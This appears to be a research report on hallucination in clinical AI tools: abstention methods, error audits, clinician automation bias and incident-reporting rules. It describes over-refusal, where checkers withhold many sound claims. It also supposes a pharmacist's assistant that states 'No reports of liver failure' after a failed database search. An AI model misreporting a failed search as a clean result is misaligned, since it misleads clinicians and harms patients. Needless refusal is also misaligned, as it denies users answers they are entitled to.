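As a model writes each token, it computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. *ClinTrace*, the method presented in *From Attribution to Abstention*, uses these weights to score each sentence of a clinical summary. For each new token, it averages the weights across the whole model and adds up the total for each source sentence:

*c* = max over source sentences *S* of ∑ᵢ∈*S* *a*(*i*)

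Here *a*(*i*) is the average weight on source token *i*. The value of *c* is high when the model drew mostly on one source sentence and low when its attention was spread out. The method then combines the values of *c* for the tokens in each summary sentence, for example by averaging them, and flags the lowest-scoring sentences for a clinician.

The researchers tested this on summaries of medical conversations and radiology reports. With HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, the source fully supported 61.7% of the summary sentences. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences raised the share among those remaining to 72.6%. The share rose to 76.8% when 40% were withheld and 80.4% when 60% were withheld.

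The first cutoff withheld 600 of the model's 3,000 sentences, and about 490 of those lacked full support. But about 660 of the original 1,150 sentences that lacked full support remained. Keeping only 40% of all the sentences would reduce that number to about 235, but would also discard nearly half of the well-supported sentences.

The signal was much weaker for Qwen3-8B, a general model. It scored 0.59 at separating supported from unsupported sentences, compared with 0.77 for the medical model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers credit medical training for the difference, but they compared only two models, which also differ in other ways. Simply measuring each summary sentence's similarity to the source worked about as well for the medical model (0.76) and better for the general one (0.70). This method also works with commercial models that don't reveal their attention weights.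 For all these results, a language model labeled the sentences, with a manual check of 100.

### Guarantees from conformal methods

Conformal methods choose a cutoff from past questions in a way that carries a statistical guarantee. The operator collects *n* questions with known answers and sets *α*, the highest acceptable error rate per question. If *W* is the number of these questions that the system would answer wrongly at a given cutoff, the operator uses the lowest cutoff for which

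(*W* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 199 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the system may answer at most 9 wrongly, since (9 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 5%. The chance that it answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%, averaged over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. This guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but the system then has to abstain more often.

This version limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, which is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. If the system answers only 40% of questions, errors on 5% of all questions would mean that 12.5% of its answers are wrong.

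The guarantee assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. Clinical data often break this assumption. A new drug or guideline brings questions unlike the old ones, another hospital has different patients and record formats, and an update to the model or index changes the system itself. Questions about the same patient are also not independent. The guarantee depends on correct labels too, and the experts in Kim and colleagues' study agreed only moderately on which statements were factual.

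Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average across all questions. If 4% of questions concern new drugs, the system could get every one of them wrong and still meet a 5% limit. A separate cutoff for new drugs would help, but it needs its own labeled questions. With fewer than 19 of these, the formula can't meet a 5% limit even if the system never answers.

Moon's results show that a cutoff can transfer badly to new questions, although the calibration method was simpler and had no conformal guarantee. Moon calibrated the models' self-assessments on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and applied them to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. Calibrating on PopQA and moving to TriviaQA made the models too cautious, which is the safer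 mistake. Operators may therefore do better to calibrate on questions harder than the ones they expect.

### Withholding single claims

An answer about a drug may contain some claims that the evidence supports and others that it doesn't, so withholding the whole answer would also withhold the supported claims. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Kan, 2026) presents a system that decides claim by claim. The system scores each claim from 0 to 1 for support, conflict and limitation, using the highest score across passages for each. It then assigns the claim one of four statuses, with different rules for different kinds of question, such as those about dosage or pregnancy.

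Suppose that the retrieved papers disagree about whether drug Y harms the liver by itself. The pharmacist's answer could then include all four statuses.

| Claim | Status | What the answer should contain |
|---|---|---|
| An acetaminophen overdose can cause liver failure. | Certified | The claim and its source |
| Three patients developed acute liver failure on drug Y. | Condition-limited | The claim, with the fact that all three had taken an overdose of acetaminophen |
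| Drug Y by itself harms the liver. | Conflicting | Both findings, and the fact that they disagree |
| Drug X has caused liver failure. | Omitted | No such claim |

The statuses determine whether the system gives a full or partial answer, reports a conflict or abstains. Kan tested the system on 319 questions drawn from drug labels, FAERS and PubMed. The "usable" claims in the table are those labeled as supported in the test.

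| System | Unsupported critical claims | Usable claims kept | Correct type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| States every claim | 8.8% | 100% | 58.6% |
| Answers fully or abstains | 0% | 76.6% | 46.7% |
| Uses the same thresholds for all questions | 0% | 97.3% | 55.2% |
| Full system | 0% | 99.7% | 90.0% |

The system that could only answer or abstain lost almost a quarter of the usable claims, which supports deciding claim by claim what to withhold. The zeros come from about 300 claims, so Kan puts the upper limit on the full system's true rate at 1.2%.

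Other results suggest that the test is a poor measure of how well the system reads evidence. A rule based only on the kind of question and its source, not the evidence, chose the correct type of response 93.1% of the time, more often than the full system did. After Kan shuffled the evidence among the questions, the full system still had no unsupported critical claims and kept 97.1% of the usable claims on 78 questions with unfamiliar sources. This is possible because the test compares claims with labels, not with the passages the system used, so it would miss a claim about drug X that rested on a paper about drug Y. The labels are also approximate, since human review confirmed only 73 of the 100 checked.

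In a separate test, Kan removed all the sources from 633 questions. Both the full system and the one with the same thresholds for all questions abstained every time. That is the minimum to expect, because a claim with no passages gets no support score. The pharmacist's search is a harder case because it returns sixteen passages about the wrong drug. The main test had no questions where the system should have abstained, and Kan acknowledges that it still needs testing on natural cases.

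Removing a claim can also distort what is left. Dropping the overdoses but keeping the three cases of liver failure, for instance, would mislead the reader. If the system dropped the claim about drug X without saying so, the pharmacist might take the findings on Y as the answer. The system should therefore recheck the edited answer and disclose any gap relevant to the question.

### The cost of refusing too often

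Most claims in a reasonably good system are sound, so even an accurate checker can withhold more sound claims than unsupported ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims lack support, and a checker catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It withholds 45 unsupported claims and 95 sound ones. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) cites a benchmark in which such false alarms could dominate even when the checker caught most errors. DrugClaw had the same problem with whole answers, withholding hundreds that its sources contained.

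The scoring rule at the start of this section gives a refusal a score of 0, as if it did no harm. But a clinician who gets no answer may lose time or miss useful evidence. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but objects to what they would do to the user experience. If an error costs *c* points and a refusal costs *s*, answering pays when

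*p* > (*c* − *s*) / (1 + *c*)

Suppose that an error loses 9 points and that a refusal always sends the pharmacist to a general chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. The chatbot's expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so a refusal also scores −2 and the threshold for answering falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The assistant should therefore answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the tool the pharmacist would use instead. In practice, some users would consult a colleague or the drug's label, so the threshold would be between 0.7 and 0.9. Operators could estimate it by finding out what users do after a refusal.

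A refusal can also mislead. A busy reader could easily take "I found no evidence of liver failure with drug X" as reassurance about the drug. That mistake could be as harmful as a false answer, and a test that counts every refusal as cautious would not detect it.

### A useful refusal

A refusal does less harm if it tells the user what the system searched, what it did not find and where to look next. For drug X, the assistant could write:

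> "I can't tell you whether drug X has been linked to liver failure. I searched an index of published papers that was last updated five months ago, before the drug's approval, and found nothing about it. I did not search FAERS or the drug's label. The closest results describe three patients taking drug Y, from the same class, who had liver failure after an acetaminophen overdose. They don't show whether drug X is safe for the liver. The current label and the approval trials are the best places to check next."

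This answer opens with the limit on what the assistant knows, so a reader who stops after one sentence is not reassured. The date of the index explains why the search failed, and the list of unsearched sources keeps the pharmacist from assuming the assistant checked them. The answer still includes the findings on drug Y and attributes them to that drug.

The software should use its own search log to fill in the names of the sources, the dates and the number of results. If the language model wrote these details from memory, it could describe a search that never took place.

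## How often it happens in use and whether clinicians notice

Benchmarks show how a system can fail, but the failure rate in ordinary work also depends on what people ask and what the system searches. Several hospitals have counted errors in tools their own staff use. Most of these counts cover summaries of patient records, and there is much less evidence about literature assistants.

### Counts from hospital tools

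In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues released an evaluation of Epic IP Insights, which summarizes patients' records at a group of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an automated detector that split the summaries into short claims and flagged hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven per summary.

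Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as fabricated, which assumes that the detector was always right. The detector disagreed with the physicians on nine of the 295 claims. If it disagreed that often throughout, the true fabrication rate could be from about 9% to 15%, and five summaries are little evidence even for that range.

The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a good selection might still cover most of what matters, but a hallucination rate doesn't measure what was left out. Omitting an old penicillin allergy, for example, wouldn't count as a hallucination. Some tools can't process a long record in full. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an older Epic tool with a limit of 8,192 tokens for the notes and the summary together.

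The researchers also compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. A clinician who regenerates a summary after checking it therefore has to check the new one too.

Stanford's ChatEHR can give the model a patient's whole record, in pieces if necessary. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) had a language model check 719 summaries from the first 12 weeks after the tool's wide release in September 2025. It counted an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted the record) per summary. In an earlier pilot, the errors mostly involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, and the overall plan of care.

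Automated checkers can overstate the number of unsupported claims. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues report on the 187 claims in which reviewers found nothing fabricated. A language model had flagged 17 of them (9.1%) as unsupported, but the reviewers found support for 11 in the patients' charts. Of the remaining six (3.2%), two were true but lacked a proper citation. In Masimov and colleagues' study of answers about heart disease, 284 of 606 flags marked real hallucinations, 235 were the checker's mistakes, and the rest came from differences between guidelines or between versions of them. The ChatEHR figures come from the same kind of automated check as Scout's, so they may also be too high.

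### Audits of literature assistants

OpenEvidence seems to fabricate references very rarely. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 prompts and examined all 4,979 references in its answers. They confirmed no fabrications and found three attribution errors. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of fabricated references on similar prompts is probably below 0.06%.

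They did not test whether the references supported the answers, but other researchers have found problems with this support. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, which reviewed 11 evaluations, reports errors of interpretation despite accurate citations. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a medical librarians' blog post, describes a study in which Paije Wilson and four colleagues asked OpenEvidence about drug treatments and found that it summarized some of its sources inaccurately. Both sources show that these errors occur, but neither gives the share of claims affected, which an operator or pharmacist would need.

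Comparisons of overall quality don't show how often unsupported claims occur in use or whether clinicians notice them. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a vendor's blog post, contrasts two studies from 2026. One found general models ahead of OpenEvidence on exam questions, a health benchmark and 100 physicians' queries. In the other, 149 physicians graded answers to 620 queries that people had submitted to OpenEvidence itself, and OpenEvidence came out ahead, including on the quality of its sources. The two studies used different questions, graders and model versions.

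### Why the rates can't be ranked

Published error rates often use different units. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Asgari and colleagues, also using a version of GPT-4, found them in 1.47% of sentences. The first rate is almost 30 times the second, but counting by note instead of by sentence could raise the second to 42% as well.

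If each claim in an answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per claim and 20 claims, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The table extends the calculation to a summary of 60 claims, about the average for Epic IP Insights, and to five answers of 20 claims each, given to clinicians asking about one patient.

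| Error rate per claim | One answer (20 claims) | One summary (60 claims) | One patient (100 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 99% |

Errors tend to cluster, for instance because one misread note can make several claims wrong. With a 1% error rate and 20 claims per answer, the share of answers with an error could be as low as 1%, if every claim in the affected answers was wrong, or as high as 20%, if no answer had more than one error. ChatEHR's results suggest some clustering. If its average of 2.33 errors per summary had been spread at random over summaries of similar length, about 32% of them would have had at most one error, but 50% did. Differences in length could explain part of this gap, but either way, a formula that assumes such a random spread would overstate how many summaries had errors.

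The strictness of the judge can affect the measured rate as much as the unit does. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) compares three ways of judging notes from the same 100 consultations. The hallucination rate was 35.2% when a language model was told to accept only literal support, 9.1% when its instructions allowed for clinical inference, and 10.4% when humans annotated the notes. The lenient judge's rate was close to the human rate, but the two may have flagged different claims.

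Studies also differ in how serious an error must be to count. Kornblith reports that only three errors scored 4 or more on a harm scale that ran to 7, where 4 meant potential for permanent harm. The same summaries could therefore have an error rate of 42% or close to zero, depending on which errors count. The type of document matters too, and *CuraView* (2026), a paper on checking discharge summaries, cautions against directly comparing question answering, clinical summaries and radiology reports.

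Comparisons are safest when the method stays the same. Shah and colleagues used the same check before and after ChatEHR's wide release, and the average number of unsupported claims per summary fell from 2.49 to 2.33. This is reasonable evidence that quality did not decline as more people began using the tool, even if both numbers are too high.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

An unsupported claim does less harm if the reader notices it. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a survey of 20 emergency and trauma surgery physicians at four German hospitals. Each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5 and decided whether to act on them. Half the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations.

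The physicians would have acted on 31 of 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of 40 false ones (58%). They rated the accuracy of the true abstracts at 3.15 on average and the false ones at 2.88, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample is small, and a decision in a survey is easier to make than one about a patient. The task was also hard, because a reader who has only an abstract must already know that a claim is false to reject it. But a busy clinician who reads a generated answer without opening its sources is in much the same position.

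Wrong advice can also make physicians' own reasoning worse. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice given to one group, and that group reasoned significantly worse. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so such training is not enough protection by itself.

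Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations made diagnoses by 111 medical students less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over no explanation. More experience probably helps. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a skin-diagnosis study with nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians. Fluent explanations made laypeople trust the AI more whether or not it was right. This effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

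Warnings about particular answers can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't separate their effects. Like other checkers tested on artificial errors, the traffic light might do worse on natural ones.

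Good writing can discourage clinicians from editing. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, a study at NYU Langone Health, residents with limited time edited AI-written and physician-written summaries of hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the residents changed a smaller share of the AI-written text than of the physician-written text, although senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries.

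### When clinicians did catch them

The best evidence that review works comes from a trial in a children's emergency department, described in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents drafted either conventionally or with a language model. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts analysed. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, but only 58 of these came from the AI group, so the true rate in that group could still be as high as about 5%.

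These clinicians were much better at catching unsupported additions than the German physicians were at catching false abstracts, probably because a doctor who has just examined a child remembers what happened, while the readers of the abstracts had no such memory to check the text against. The doctors may have missed the wrong abbreviations because they looked like their own notes written out in full. If this explanation is right, the pharmacist asking about drug X is more like the German physicians, because a pharmacist has little experience with a new drug to check an answer against.

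Other studies suggest that AI summaries can be about as good as physicians' own. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital and found no significant difference in correctness, but both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%.

A system can also improve care by finding something that people missed. One ChatEHR user could not identify a tumor after nearly 70 laboratory stains. The tool found a diagnosis from another institution in the patient's record, which led to a specialist review and a definite answer. This is one anecdote, but error counts leave out such benefits.

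### Citations and the cost of checking

None of the trials of wrong advice compared the same advice with and without citations, so the effect of citations on clinicians' trust is partly an inference. Clinicians do value citations. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician, told JMIR that OpenEvidence gives better answers than general models, partly because it provides references. An answer with references seems to rest on evidence even if nobody opens them.

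Clinicians can also learn from experience not to open the source documents. At the rate reviewers found in Scout's output, a clinician would need to check about 31 claims to find one that lacked support. After a few dozen checks that turned up nothing, many people would reasonably stop. Shah and colleagues warn that users may check less in this way as they get used to AI-written text, and recommend tracking how often users open the source documents. Hospitals could do this with ordinary usage logs, which would show whether clinicians follow a policy of "always verify".

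Scout's trial shows why checking every claim is unrealistic. Twenty clinical staff completed tasks such as filling in a form for a cancer meeting, half of them with Scout and half with the record system alone. Scout reduced the average time by 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, even though participants were told to verify their work. But the five outputs that reviewers examined by hand had about 37 claims each. If that is typical, six minutes allows less than 10 seconds per claim, including time to write the request and wait for the answer. The participants almost certainly checked only some of the claims, and spending another six seconds on each would have made the tasks take about as long as they did without Scout.

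The selective checking did no measurable harm. Senior physicians who didn't know which tool the participants had used rated the work done with Scout as no less accurate and somewhat more complete. Participants thought they had performed slightly worse with Scout, perhaps because they had not found the information themselves.

Other tools save less time. Ratings of finished text, like the Dutch ones, don't measure the work of correcting it. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, most of the doctors using an AI note-taker had to review and adjust nearly every summary, though they still found it convenient to start from a draft. epocrates describes a 10-week Stanford pilot in which 11 hospital physicians could use, edit or ignore overnight drafts. The researchers reported minimal safety risk and an association with less burnout, but only modest time savings. The safety results came from the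 physicians' own reports, which can't include errors they overlooked.

A reader who can check only a few claims should choose those where an error would be both harmful and hard to see. In Masimov and colleagues' audit, two-thirds of the confirmed types of hallucination were wrong numerical thresholds or changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation, which look normal on the page. Only about a tenth were fabricated attributions. The pharmacist should first check whether the cited paper is about drug X.

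## Where incidents are reported and who must report them

Suppose the pharmacist's assistant searches FAERS for reports of liver failure with drug X. The database holds two, but a fault in the search tool returns an empty list marked as a success, and the assistant writes, "No reports of liver failure with drug X." The pharmacist passes this on to a doctor, who keeps a patient on the drug despite rising liver enzymes. Two weeks later the patient has liver failure.

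The doctor may well report this as a suspected reaction to drug X, and the drug's manufacturer also has reporting duties. That report would help the next person who searches FAERS. But it probably wouldn't mention the assistant, which the doctor never used, and a report about the software has to go somewhere else.

### Five places to report one answer

The table shows the main routes for a US hospital.

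| Where the report can go | Who must send it | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own incident system | Staff, under hospital policy | Usually any event that harmed a patient or could have |
| A patient safety organization | Nobody | None |
| The vendor | The hospital, if the software is a medical device | A death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to |
| The FDA | The vendor, if the software is a device, and the hospital too if a patient died | A death or serious injury, or (for the vendor) a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again |
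| A public AI incident database | Nobody | None |

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must track medical errors and analyze their causes, and some states also require reports of certain serious events. These rules aren't specific to software, so the hospital could easily record this case as a medication error without examining the assistant.

Patient safety organizations collect reports from many hospitals and look for patterns. Federal law keeps the reports confidential and generally out of lawsuits, which makes hospitals more willing to send them but also keeps them from the public. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, opened its reporting network to AI-related risks in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). ECRI's network is probably the most natural place to report the pharmacist's case, because a hospital can do so without first deciding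 whether the assistant is a medical device.

Of the five, only the vendor can find out whether other hospitals got the same false answer. If the assistant is a device, the hospital has 10 working days to report the injury to the vendor. The vendor then has 30 calendar days to report it to the FDA, or 5 working days if the vendor has to act urgently to protect other patients. A doctor's private office doesn't have to report the injury. If the assistant isn't a device, the hospital has to tell the vendor only when their contract requires it.

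Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news stories. A hospital would first have to remove anything that identified the patient, and few hospitals have much reason to publicize their own mistakes.

### When software is a medical device

The compulsory routes to the vendor and the FDA therefore depend on whether the assistant is a medical device. In US law, software is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress excluded software that meets four conditions:

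1. It does not analyze medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

A literature assistant for pharmacists would probably meet all four criteria for this exclusion. Its citations help it meet the last one because the pharmacist can open the papers. If it meets all four, nobody would have to report the patient's liver failure to the FDA. A version for patients would not qualify, because the exclusion covers only software for professionals.

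The false answer about FAERS, "No reports of liver failure with drug X", is a harder case because there is no paper for the pharmacist to open. The pharmacist could review the basis for the answer only if the assistant displayed its search and the results, so a tool that hides its searches arguably fails the fourth condition whenever it reports that no records exist.

The same tool can also move toward the boundary during a conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a tool that starts with general information and becomes more directive. The pharmacist might begin by asking what is known about drug X and end by asking whether a particular patient should stop taking it.

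### What the FDA's device reports can show

The FDA's database of device reports, long known as MAUDE, holds mandatory reports from manufacturers, importers and hospitals, and voluntary reports from clinicians and patients. A report names the device and the type of event, and usually includes a short account of what happened.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about the 1,357 devices on the FDA's list of authorized devices that use AI. At least 115 of these reports, or about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

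Neither number is a count of AI errors. The FDA cautions that the reports often lack detail, that it redacts trade secrets from them, that several can describe the same incident, and that reports alone can't establish blame. Its list of AI devices is also incomplete. The 115 could include ordinary software faults, such as a frozen screen, and could leave out AI failures that reporters described in different terms.

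The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years it was on sale before its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The agency has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The increase is a reason to investigate, but the figures don't include how many operations used the system in each period. Two patients who had strokes have filed lawsuits alleging that the AI contributed to them. The owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

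At least 16 other reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, but declined to explain every case in full. The reports alone don't give an outsider enough information to determine whose account is correct.

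*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports on AI devices. Handley, Krevat and colleagues judged that 108 were potentially related to the AI, but another 148, about a third, contained too little information to tell. One likely reason is that the reporting form suits physical equipment. It has fields for details such as a serial number, which help to trace a faulty infusion pump, but no specific field for a prompt or the passages that a search returned. The person reporting may not have seen these either.

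We can also learn very little from the count about systems like the pharmacist's. The AI in authorized devices mostly analyzes images and signals, and many tools that write answers for clinicians aren't on the list because they aren't devices. The 1,401 reports are therefore not evidence about hallucination.

Even a detailed report needs someone to examine it, and the FDA has lost some of its AI staff. Reuters found that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit left after cuts in early 2025, and that a second unit, which worked on AI device policy, lost about a third of its staff. A government spokesperson said the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

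### The FDA's consultation and who should answer for errors

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by October 19. It proposes judging a device's risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do. The pharmacist's assistant would rate fairly low on independence, because it only supplies information, and high on potential harm.

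According to Arnold & Porter, the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of output. The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model, and how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

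Unlike incident reporting, sampling doesn't depend on somebody noticing an error. But a random sample can easily miss rare errors, so reviewers would need to add extra examples of them, as CIOMS recommends for drug-safety systems.

The paper is not binding, proposes no policy change, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but insists that "device" should not include software outside the legal definition. If the FDA agrees, better monitoring of devices would not cover a literature assistant that Congress has excluded from that definition.

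Much of the disagreement is over who should be responsible when a device is wrong. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because they believe the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. In a brief published in November, the AMA holds that physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy the tools each have distinct duties, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). It argues that physicians shouldn't be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when so much of a tool's development and deployment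 is outside their control.

The argument for holding the developer responsible for the false answer about drug X is strong. The pharmacist saw a confidently worded sentence and could not have known that the search had failed. The developer could have tested the search tool with a drug known to have reports and made the assistant show the result of each search.

If the assistant had displayed "FAERS search failed" and the pharmacist had ignored it, the pharmacist would bear more of the blame. If an old allergy had gone unnoticed because a hospital had limited searches to the last two years of a patient's record, the hospital would bear much of the blame. The AMA's three-way division fits these cases better than a rule that always holds the developer responsible, although the AMA has an obvious interest in limiting physicians' responsibility.

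Dividing responsibility can also leave each party assuming that another will report the problem. Separating the duty to report from the question of fault would help. The developer can usually see most of what happened inside the system, and the hospital can see what happened to the patient, so both could have a duty to report what they know. US device rules work roughly this way, since neither the hospital nor the manufacturer has to accept blame to file a report, but those rules don't apply to most of the tools in question.

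### The United Kingdom

Device manufacturers in the UK must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Clinicians and patients can voluntarily report problems through its Yellow Card scheme. Many clinicians don't know that the scheme covers AI devices, according to *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of evidence submitted to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that respondents also complained of underreporting and inconsistent reports.

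The MHRA set up the Commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. The Commission published its final report, *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), on September 10, 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the Commission's main proposals on safety after approval. Regulators would monitor AI devices continuously while they are in use, the public could look up a device's safety record, including adverse incidents, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers.

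According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission also wants more regular reports on how devices perform, a better Yellow Card scheme, and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks. Reports of declining performance could be especially useful for systems that write answers, because a vendor might notice that a new model version had doubled the rate of unsupported claims before anyone could link an injury to it.

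The Commission's position on responsibility is close to the AMA's. It proposes that manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties, and that contracts between manufacturers and providers set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff don't bear all the responsibility. Browne Jacobson reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group considered the current law on liability insufficient or saw significant gaps in it.

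The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026, but this has not yet changed anyone's duty to report. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the first steps, including draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices and a full timetable by spring 2027. The MHRA will also consult next year on which AI products count as devices. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), the MHRA has opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its program for testing AI devices under supervision, and this phase will focus on monitoring after release.

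The consultation on what counts as a device may matter most, because some widely used tools are outside the rules. AI scribes listen to patient appointments and write the notes. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 are in use in England and that the MHRA has not classified them as medical devices. MHRA guidance quoted by HTN is slightly less sweeping, since it counts some voice tools as devices but excludes those intended only to transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review.

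Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, has collected examples of errors by AI scribes. One patient read in their record that they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe had dropped "null". Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. If these scribes only transcribe and summarize, the device rules do not require their makers to report these errors, although a lost negation can change a patient's treatment.

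The Commission's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* noted that governance, oversight or training might deal with some problems better than national regulation. That could be true of scribes, since regulating every note-taking tool as a medical device would be slow and costly. But if scribes aren't regulated as devices, another body has to collect reports of their errors. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients across the health service, has started to look at voice tools in hospitals, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). An investigation can explain how errors happen, but the errors still need to be counted routinely.

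### The European Union

Two sets of EU reporting rules could apply to a false answer. Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities, a system known as device vigilance. Article 73 of the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A hospital that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities.

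| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers of devices | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Deadline after a death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Deadline after other serious harm to health | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unexpected | 15 days |
| Does it cover harm that nearly happened? | Yes, if the incident might have led to serious harm | No |
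| Start date | Already in force | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

The deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, and both laws require it to report sooner if it can. An EU amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the start dates for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later one applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including many medical devices.

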